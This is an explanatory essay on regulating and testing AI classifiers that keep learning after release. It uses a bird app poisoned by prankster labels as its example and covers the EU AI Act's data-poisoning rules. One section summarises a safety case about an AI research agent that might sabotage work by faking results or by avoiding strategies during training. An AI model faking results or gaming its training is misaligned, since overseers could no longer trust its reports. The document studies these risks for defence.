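$D_t$ is the mix of photographs that people are sending at time $t$, with their correct labels. Suppose the floor $c$ is 95%, the app is 97% accurate, and 200 of the day's 240,000 photographs show cats. If the app starts calling every cat a duck, its accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, so it still meets the floor. An overall floor would detect a general collapse in accuracy, but detecting the prank would require a separate floor for cats. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) lists four choices behind any such requirement: which measures of performance to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

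A third requirement is that the same photograph always gets the same answer:

$$f_t(x) = f_s(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and all times } s \text{ and } t$$

The operator can check whether the app's answers have stayed the same without knowing the right ones. Resubmitting last month's photograph of a cat would reveal the prank. But if the app called a coot a duck on its first day, the requirement forces it to keep making that mistake. If the requirement covers every possible photograph, the app must always give the same answers as its first version, which has the same effect as freezing it. A weaker rule could cover only photographs that users have already submitted, but it wouldn't apply to a new picture of a cat, which has no earlier answer to match.

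The last requirement limits how many answers one update can change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f_{t+1}(x) \ne f_t(x)\big] \le d$$

On a fixed mix of photographs $D$, this also means that a single update can't lower accuracy by more than $d$, because an answer can become wrong only by changing. But if $d$ is 1%, the update that labels cats as ducks passes, because cats are only 0.08% of the photographs. The limit also allows the ratchet described earlier, because small changes can add up over many updates. And an update that corrected 2% of the answers would break the limit, just like one that made 2% wrong.

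The bird app is a fairly favourable case for requirements on outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that requirements for accuracy and consistency suit tasks that are easy to specify, such as image recognition tested on labelled photographs. They fit much less well when an AI agent carries out an open-ended task.

### The argument from change

The case that such requirements are hard to meet has four premises:

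1. A test certifies one version of the app, and another version is soon in use.
2. No list of test photographs can cover everything that users will photograph.
3. Someone other than the users has to decide which answers are correct, although the operator built the app to accept users' corrections.
4. Requiring constant answers conflicts with the purpose of learning.

All four are partly true, but a good objection to each shows that some matter much more than others.

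### Retesting every version

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, evaluators of today's language models test a fixed model, and their result stays valid until the next update. If the bird app receives 10,000 corrections an hour and learns from each as it arrives, a result stays valid for about a third of a second.

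A computer can repeat the test automatically. The system described in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) does this whenever developers submit a new version. The operator writes conditions using three numbers: the new version's accuracy, the old version's accuracy, and the share of answers that differ between them. One of the most popular combinations requires the new version to be more accurate than the old one without changing too many answers.

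Accuracy measured on a sample is only an estimate, so the system works out how many labelled examples the test needs. For one version, to measure accuracy within $\varepsilon$ with a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the basic formula is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Testing one version with a tolerance of one percentage point and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error takes about 46,000 labelled photographs. Testing 32 versions takes about 63,000 if nobody uses the results to shape the next version. If developers see whether each version passes or fails, they can adjust the next one to suit the test set. There are $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and fails, and allowing for all of them raises the number of photographs to about 157,000.

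That last method would be impractical for an online learner. Each further version adds about 3,500 labels, so an hour of updates, or 10,000 versions, would need 35 million. Renggli and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer labels, in which the operator replaces the test set as soon as the result first changes, say from pass to fail. Until then only one sequence of results is possible, an unbroken run of passes, so the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. By their formula, 10,000 versions would need about 92,000 labels.

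An operator therefore has enough labels to test every version but may lack the computing power, because running 92,000 photographs through 10,000 versions an hour takes over 900 million classifications. Most operators would sensibly combine an hour's corrections into one update and test that.

Some tests need fewer labels or none. The operator can run both versions on unlabelled photographs and count how many answers changed. To compare the versions' accuracy, staff need to label only the photographs on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 10% of the photographs, Renggli and colleagues calculate that about 2,200 new labels per version are enough for a tolerance of one point.

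All these figures are reliable only if the test photographs still resemble what users send and still have the right labels. The system can't detect when this stops being true, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation.

### Certifying versions before they exist

An operator can also prove in advance that a range of future versions will meet a requirement. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues compute a region of parameter values in which every model meets the requirement. If an update would take the model outside that region, their method moves it back to the nearest point inside.

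In the original bird app, the region is easy to find. Cats at 8 keep the right label as long as the duck prototype stays below 6, so the program can cap the prototype at 5.9. With that cap, no sequence of false labels, however long, can make the app label those cats as ducks. To protect squirrels as well, the program would have to cap the prototype just below 2.

For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each parameter a range and calculate how far the outputs could move if every parameter stayed within its range. This takes at most four times as much computing as running the network once. But the calculation overstates the possible movement, more so in larger and deeper networks. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be allowed almost no change.

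Their guarantee covers the original task but doesn't ensure that the model will learn anything new, so a program that never updates the model meets their definition. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a network confined to its certified region reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some of the second task's data to choose which parameters could move, but the operator of a bird app may have no sample of the photographs that users will take next year. On other tests, the method matched or beat established ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee.

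The first premise is therefore true of any single test, but an operator can still meet the requirement by retesting before each release or confining the model to a certified region. Both methods slow or restrict the app's learning.

### Photographs nobody listed

The operator could protect a few core classes, such as cats, dogs and people, by testing a random sample of photographs from each, since nobody could list every photograph of a cat. If the app correctly labels all 3,000 photographs in a random sample of cats, the operator can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 of the photographs the sample was drawn from.

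That claim applies only to photographs taken in the same way as those in the sample, and a prankster doesn't choose photographs at random. In the nearest-neighbour version of the app, three mislabelled pictures of one tabby can make the app label new pictures of that tabby as ducks while it still labels all 3,000 test cats correctly. The operator also has to think of the classes, and one who worries about cats may forget garden ornaments or the wooden decoys that hunters float among real ducks.

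The second premise still holds despite this objection, although protecting core classes makes the worst mistakes less likely. Nobody can test a frozen classifier on every input before its first day of use either. But if it labels a million photographs of cats correctly, it will give the same answers to those photographs next year, so its operator can build up evidence through use. When a classifier keeps learning, its past successes are weaker evidence, because a different version produced them.

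### Who decides what is correct

The accuracy floor depends on the right label $y$ for every photograph, which someone has to supply. Users are the cheapest source, but if enough of them mislabel photographs, an app can pass the test by giving wrong answers. Suppose pranksters send 150 of the day's 200 photographs of cats and label them all "duck", while honest users label the other 50 "not a bird". By these labels, an app that always answers "not a bird" is 25% accurate on cats, and one that always answers "duck" is 75% accurate. To meet a floor of 70% for cats, the operator would therefore have to make the app call cats ducks.

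Expert taxonomies are a good reply in the case of birds. The Clements checklist settles which species exist, and experienced birders can use it to label a test set. They may disagree about blurred photographs, but the operator can leave those out or accept more than one answer. This doesn't refute the third premise, because the experts are an authority other than the users. But it makes the premise much less of an obstacle, since the operator can pay the experts or persuade them to help.

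Spam has no such checklist. Even with a checklist for birds, the operator still has to decide whether 95% accuracy is enough, and whether calling a cat a duck is worse than confusing two gulls.

### Constancy where the truth is constant

The fourth premise is convincing only if the requirement covers every answer. An operator could instead require constant answers where the truth is constant, and let the others change. For photographs on the list, the requirement becomes

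$$f_t(x) = y_t(x)$$

where $y_t(x)$ is the answer that the chosen authority gives at time $t$. For a cat it stays the same indefinitely. For a toucan photographed in Costa Rica, it may change on the day the checklist splits the species. The app then needs time to catch up, so a workable requirement would include a deadline, such as the next release.

In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) define robustness as sustained performance when the task or the environment changes. They distinguish three ways to achieve it. An invariant system doesn't react to a change. A responsive system reacts but doesn't learn, so it will react the same way if the situation occurs again. An adaptive system learns from the change and uses what it learned in later situations. Other things being equal, they prefer invariant systems, because these need no time to adjust. But they expect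 successful responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes.

A system can combine the three. The bird app could have a frozen component that recognises cats and dogs, use the location of each photograph to choose between similar species, and learn the appearance of birds from its users. Because of the frozen component, the promise about cats would hold even if pranksters ruined the rest. But freezing it makes the app less flexible, because users can't correct that component's mistakes.

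The premise also doesn't apply to wrong answers. If the app calls a coot a duck, nobody wants it to keep doing so, and a requirement that protects only right answers lets it learn the correct name.

### Online learning and frequent retraining

The strongest arguments are the difficulty of listing photographs and the need for an authority, but both also apply to a model that its operator retrains every month. Such a model still meets photographs that nobody tested, and someone still has to say what they show. The conflict over constancy also remains, since users who see a new answer don't care whether the app learned it in a second or a month.

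Online learning leaves the operator less time to find an error before users see it. The operator can regain that time by letting a copy of the classifier learn while an older version answers users, as in the US Navy design described earlier.

### Continued training as a safeguard

Changes in the inputs, like learning, can also make a classifier violate a requirement, and a frozen model has no way to recover. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* trained a small network on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. With its parameters unchanged, the network classified every digit correctly at rotations of 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. To meet a minimum accuracy at every time $t$, somebody would have had to update the network.

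Continued training can also resist pranksters if the operator controls part of the data. Suppose that after every "duck" label from a user, the operator trains the original app, still with its constant step of 0.01, on one trusted photograph of a duck. Each prankster's cat moves the prototype towards 8, and each trusted duck moves it back towards 0. Even if every user label comes from a prankster with a cat, the prototype never passes 4.02, so the app never classifies a cat as a duck. Sending the cats in a burst doesn't help the pranksters, because a trusted duck follows each cat.

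The trusted duck photographs also limit how far the prototype follows legitimate changes. If a new camera shifts users' duck photographs from 0 to 2, the prototype settles near 1 until the operator adds trusted photographs from that camera. And 4.02 is still far enough for the classifier to label squirrels as ducks.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on continued training for a much more capable system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The aim is to make honesty the winning strategy.

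Their argument has four steps. Training teaches the agent to debate well. Debating well makes it honest, apart from a small share of errors $\varepsilon'$. Continued training during use then keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$. Finally, the setting is safe enough that errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third step treats online learning as the means of meeting an output requirement. Every action the agent takes goes through a debate, and the developer retrains the agent after every $k$ actions using the same rewards as before release. If the agent's work starts to differ from what it met in training, the debates expose its new errors and the updates correct them. Over $T$ actions, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system could have a limit of the order of

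$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any single action can cost. Dividing by $T$ gives the loss per action. The first part becomes $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the agent goes on working and learning. The second becomes $\rho\,\varepsilon'$, which never shrinks, because continued training can't remove errors that the debates fail to expose.

A longer delay $k$ makes the first part larger, so faster updates are safer here. In the bird app, delay protected the model because it gave the operator time to find false labels. The cases differ in who supplies the training signal. The developer designs the debates and the judge, so each update should push the agent towards honesty, whereas a correction in the bird app pushes the model towards whatever a user typed.

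### Where continued training fails

The safety case works only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. If a single action could cause that harm, retraining after $k$ actions would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth steps both fail in these high-stakes settings. Little harm is done if a bird app calls a cat a duck for an hour. But if a classifier decides whether mushrooms are edible, one wrong answer could poison someone before it is retrained.

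The judges must also be right often enough. Random errors should average out over the course of training, but if the errors all go in the same direction, as with the coots, continued training would keep the system giving the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

Continued training may also make the agent more capable, and so give it harmful options that it didn't have when the developer judged the setting to be low-stakes. Nobody yet knows how to make sure the agent doesn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and offer it mainly as a guide to the research that would strengthen it.

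### Retraining and retesting together

The US Defense Department framework by Kapusta and colleagues, by contrast, describes an algorithm's learning after release as internal drift that the operator has to manage. The operator must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Confidence in the system lasts only as long as these activities continue.

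These are process requirements. The framework requires developers to define the claims their system must satisfy and the evidence that would support them, but it sets no acceptable level of accuracy or risk. A developer could therefore follow every step with a minimum accuracy of 95% or of 60%, if the people responsible accepted it.

Repeated testing can find a mistake that the training signal rewards, but it doesn't repair anything. Continued training can repair mistakes quickly, but only those that its signal penalizes. An operator could use both, for example by adding trusted ducks to the stream and testing each hour's version before release. However, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that full retesting can cost too much, take too long or need data that the operator no longer has.

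The trusted training photographs and the test set also need separate sources of labels. If the same birder labels both and mistakes coots for ducks, the app will learn the mistake and still pass the test.

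## What law and technical standards ask of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A bird-identification app isn't among these uses, so its operator could let users teach it to label cats as ducks without breaking the high-risk rules. An app that tells people which mushrooms are edible also seems to fall outside the rules, even though its mistakes could kill someone.

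The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

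The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected. The new dates are fixed, however, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

It also describes a transitional rule for high-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date. The Act covers these systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate treatment for systems that public authorities use. A company could release a recruitment program in early 2027 and update it from recruiters' corrections for years. Whether the Act ever covered that program might depend on whether such learning can count as a significant change of design.

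### Consistent performance

Article 15 of the Act sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reprints it in a non-binding guide to robustness. One of the guide's examples is a program that helps police detect false crime reports. When the program gets a report wrong, officers can record the right answer, and the provider (the company that develops the system) can add an anonymised copy to the training data for a later version.

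Article 15(1) requires such a program to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This requirement covers how the program performs but sets no numerical threshold. Under Article 15(3), the provider must declare the program's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Machine learning researchers often measure how much performance fluctuates by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the police program is 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% accurate in four successive quarters, the variance is 5. It would also be 5 if accuracy fell from 96% to 90% in the same steps, so a rule that required low variance would penalize improvement as much as decline.

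A more sensible interpretation is that accuracy must never fall below the level in the instructions. This would let the program improve, but like a minimum overall accuracy for the bird app, it could miss serious errors in a small group of cases, such as reports from tourists. Nolte and colleagues read another part of the Act, Annex IV, as requiring separate accuracy figures for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. If tourists were one of those groups, the errors would show up in their figure.

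"Lifecycle" could mean only the time a system is in use, or the whole period from its design to its withdrawal. Nolte and colleagues note that a provider doesn't have to meet the requirements during development, unless it tests the system in real-world conditions. The distinction between development and use suits a frozen model better than an online learner, which is still developing while people use it.

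The required level of robustness is also uncertain. Article 15(1) calls for an "appropriate" level, whereas Article 15(4) calls for systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors. Nolte and colleagues resolve the difference by treating the second phrase as an explanation of the first. The Act has special provisions for systems that continue to learn, so it evidently permits them, even though the second phrase, taken literally, would be a reason to freeze the model and so make it immune to users' false corrections. The Act also lets providers take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and accept some remaining risk.

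### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) covers errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems". For systems that continue to learn, it adds a duty to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

For example, suppose the police program wrongly labels many burglary reports from one neighbourhood as false. The police don't investigate those reports, so they find no evidence that the burglaries happened, and no officer corrects the program. If the provider trains the next version on these uncorrected answers, the program will become more confident in its mistake. AESIA's correction process wouldn't solve this by itself, because officers can correct only the errors they discover.

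A campaign of false corrections starts with the users rather than the system's outputs, so the special rule for learning systems doesn't clearly cover it. The campaign might still lead to a feedback loop later, if other users accept the wrong answers. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that the Act's treatment of systems that change after release deals almost exclusively with biased outputs that influence later decisions, and leaves out many other ways such systems can fail.

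Nolte and colleagues read the rule on feedback loops as applying specifically to online learning, not to models trained once on a fixed dataset. A program that its provider retrains every few months falls between the two. AESIA recommends extending the protective measures to retrained systems. This makes sense because the burglary example works the same way whether the program learns daily or yearly. Nolte and colleagues add that even a model that never updates may break the general rule in Article 15(1) if a feedback loop makes it less accurate.

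### When a permitted user gives false corrections

Suppose a police officer is tired of reports about stolen phones and wants the program to reject more of them. He marks genuine reports as false, using his own account and a form he is allowed to use. Article 15 doesn't specify whether he is an attacker, a source of error or neither. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so the courts have not had to decide, and the analysis that follows is only an interpretation of the wording.

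Article 15(5) requires systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use ..." by exploiting vulnerabilities. The officer is attempting to alter the program's outputs, but whether he is unauthorised depends on what his permission covers. He is authorised if it covers any use of the form. If it covers only honest corrections, he has exceeded it, much as a bank clerk who is allowed to approve loans would by approving one for an invented customer. But under the second reading, a provider could change the scope of its own legal duty by rewording its terms of use.

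It is also doubtful that the officer is a third party, since he works for the police force that uses the program. A member of the public who sends false corrections to an app would fit the term better. The word in the Act is "unauthorised", but Nolte and colleagues at one point quote the paragraph as referring to "malicious third parties", which would make the officer's motive more important than his permission.

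It is unclear whether the officer has exploited a vulnerability, because the correction form worked exactly as its designers intended. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining that a program that follows rules written by people replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. The officer's method meets this criterion because a program with fixed rules would not learn from his corrections. However, the test only classifies vulnerabilities and can't prove that one exists.

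The best argument for treating him as an attacker comes later in Article 15(5), which requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that try to manipulate the training data ("data poisoning" in the Act). This part does not repeat the word "unauthorised". But it may only explain how to meet the duty at the start of the paragraph, in which case it would have the same limit.

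Article 15(4) may be a better fit. A wrong label is an error that arises from interaction with a person, and the paragraph doesn't mention motive. But Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4) as dealing with unintentional causes. If it covers only accidents, and Article 15(5) covers only people without permission, neither paragraph would cover the officer. That would be strange, because permitted users have the easiest access to a system that learns from corrections.

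A more workable interpretation is that Article 15(4) covers every false correction, and Article 15(5) adds duties if the correction is part of an attack. The provider usually can't tell from a label whether the person lied or made a mistake, so it needs defences that work in both cases.

| Who enters the false correction | Error under Article 15(4)? | Attack under Article 15(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who misunderstands a report | Yes | No, because the officer isn't trying to alter the program |
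| An officer who ticks "false" to finish work sooner | Yes, if motive is irrelevant | Probably not, because the officer doesn't care what the program learns |
| An officer who wants the program to reject similar reports | Yes, if motive is irrelevant | Yes, if "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders who misuse their access |
| An outsider with a stolen password | Yes, if motive is irrelevant | Yes |

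The classification could affect how much the provider has to do. Nolte and colleagues observe that the wording is stricter for robustness, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that this may be because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over attackers. That explanation is less convincing for false corrections, because the provider designs the form, decides who can use it and sets how far each correction moves the model. These choices limit the effect of both lies and mistakes.

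It could also affect what counts as proof of compliance. A system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act includes unintentional threats, which the AI Act puts under robustness. A certificate might therefore cover protection against officers' honest mistakes without proving that the program meets the AI Act's robustness requirement.

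### Changes determined in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If every update counted as substantial, an online learner would need one after every correction.

Article 43(4) avoids this for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system "and its performance" aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online version still has the earlier wording.

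A provider can't determine in advance which corrections users will make. It can describe the update rule, but the same rule can leave the bird app's duck prototype at 0 or move it almost to 8, depending on what users enter. Because the exemption refers to performance as well as the system itself, the provider would probably also have to specify how far performance could change.

If the original bird app were high-risk, its provider could use a cap like the one described earlier to keep the duck prototype between 0 and 1.9, and document that range. Testing both ends of the range would cover every version in between. A large neural network has no such simple range, although certified regions of parameters could serve a similar purpose for some smaller networks.

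The provider could instead describe an update gate with a fixed minimum score. This is more practical for a large network. However, it's less clear that the exemption would apply, because the provider would have determined in advance the conditions for a change and not the change itself.

The exemption also gives providers a reason to promise little. A provider that documents an accuracy range of 60% to 100% has more freedom than one that documents 94% to 100%, as long as it can argue that 60% is appropriate for the system's purpose. For most of the uses that the Act lists directly, including recruitment and law enforcement, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Biometric systems are the main exception, since some of them need an outside assessor.

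If learning takes a system outside the documented range, the system may need a new assessment. But an online learner can cross the limit with a single correction, as the bird app did at the 138th cat. The provider may not find out until its next test, and until then people would be using a version that no assessment covered. Article 43(4) mainly governs when a provider must repeat its assessment. It limits outputs only to the extent that the provider has written limits into its documentation.

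### What the standards add

The AI Act leaves the details of measurement and testing to technical standards. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 30, 2025. The main one for robustness will be prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard that AESIA described in December 2025 as still under development.

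AESIA's own guide consists mostly of process requirements. It recommends that providers choose measures of robustness, set minimum values for them, monitor the system in use and update the documentation after each retraining. Providers should also have a way to alert a person or shut the system down if it can't maintain the minimum values. AESIA leaves these values to the provider because they depend on the system's purpose and risks.

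The guide's section on systems that continue to learn covers forgetting and changes in the data in detail. It recommends recording people's feedback so that the next version can take it into account, but it doesn't discuss what to do if the feedback is false. AESIA deals with cybersecurity in a separate guide.

One of its suggested tests shows why this matters. The provider of the police program makes copies of each report with 5% of the words changed at random, and checks how much the program's answers vary. The test would reveal a program that reacts too strongly to a single word. But if officers had taught the program to reject every report of a stolen phone, it would probably reject the altered copies too, so its answers would be stable even though they were wrong.

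In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that "robust" has no useful meaning until someone specifies what must stay stable and under which disturbances. They call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". AESIA's test measures how stable the program's answers are when the wording of a report changes, but not how stable its accuracy is when some of the corrections are false.

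Their approach could produce a requirement for that second problem. For the police program, calling a genuine report false is an especially serious error, so the share of genuine reports that it accepts should stay stable. The disturbance could be false corrections from 5% of officers, and the tolerance could be a change of one percentage point in that share. The provider would test this by training one version on checked corrections and another on the same corrections with some deliberately reversed, then comparing them on the same genuine reports. Passing would show stability only under the false corrections that the provider tried.

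Tamponi and colleagues assume that robustness testing starts with a fully trained system whose normal performance the provider already knows. A system that keeps learning has no permanent version to use as this baseline, and using the latest version each time would allow the ratchet described earlier.

They think the existing European standard on robustness is too general to solve such problems. It gives an overview of methods for assessing neural networks, and a planned addition with tests and metrics also covers only neural networks. They propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding more specific ones for fields such as healthcare. A repository of tests and good practice would support both, and providers could propose new methods for it.

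Specific standards would leave providers less room to choose convenient tests, but they would take more work to write, and the general ones are already late. The repository partly reduces this problem, because its organisers could add a test for false corrections without waiting for a new edition of a standard.

Other researchers have tried to make the Act usable before the standards arrive, including Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Working with software and compliance teams at a bank, they turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for companies that build recruitment software. The software in their example uses another company's language model to read applications, score candidates and draw up a shortlist. The recruitment provider doesn't train the model any further.

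Even so, the software may change. If the language model's supplier retrains it on ratings from the supplier's own users, candidates' scores could shift even if the recruitment provider changes nothing. The recruitment provider is responsible for the finished system's compliance, so it needs to know about the update to test the new version. Punzi and colleagues warn that such providers may struggle to get the technical information they need from the model's supplier. A provider can use a checklist to find out that the information is missing, but not to make the supplier hand it over. Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation of the checklist to future work.

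### Change control plans for medical software

A medical device that learns has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's rules for medical devices. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds it unclear how the two sets of assessment requirements apply to such a device. The main difficulty is deciding whether the device's own learning requires a new assessment.

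The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also allows manufacturers to seek authorisation for changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

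Suppose a program examines photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. The manufacturer's plan might allow retraining on new photographs, with biopsy results as a trusted source of labels. An update gate would then accept each new version only if it detected at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed test set. An online learner that changed after each correction from a doctor would be much harder to fit into such a plan, because the manufacturer would have to show how it tests each change before the change affects patients.

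Change control plans mainly regulate process, but they can include output requirements, such as the 95% in this example. They resemble the exemption in Article 43(4), except that a regulator reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to give itself freedom by promising very little.

### Liability for the consequences

The EU's new Product Liability Directive can make a company pay for harm that a defective product causes, but it doesn't tell the company how to train or test a classifier. It covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove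 that the company was careless.

This could matter for the mushroom app, which seems to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Suppose pranksters train it to label a poisonous species as edible, and someone falls ill after eating the mushroom. That person could argue that the app was defective because the public is entitled to expect a mushroom app to withstand such a prank. The company could show that it had tested every version before release, but that wouldn't be a complete defence if the app was still unsafe.

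Both sides would want to examine the version that gave the answer, but an online learner might have gone through thousands of updates before the case reached court. A company that saves old versions and a record of corrections can therefore use them both as evidence and to undo bad updates. The Directive does little about errors that cause no injury or other damage it covers, such as the bird app calling a cat a duck.
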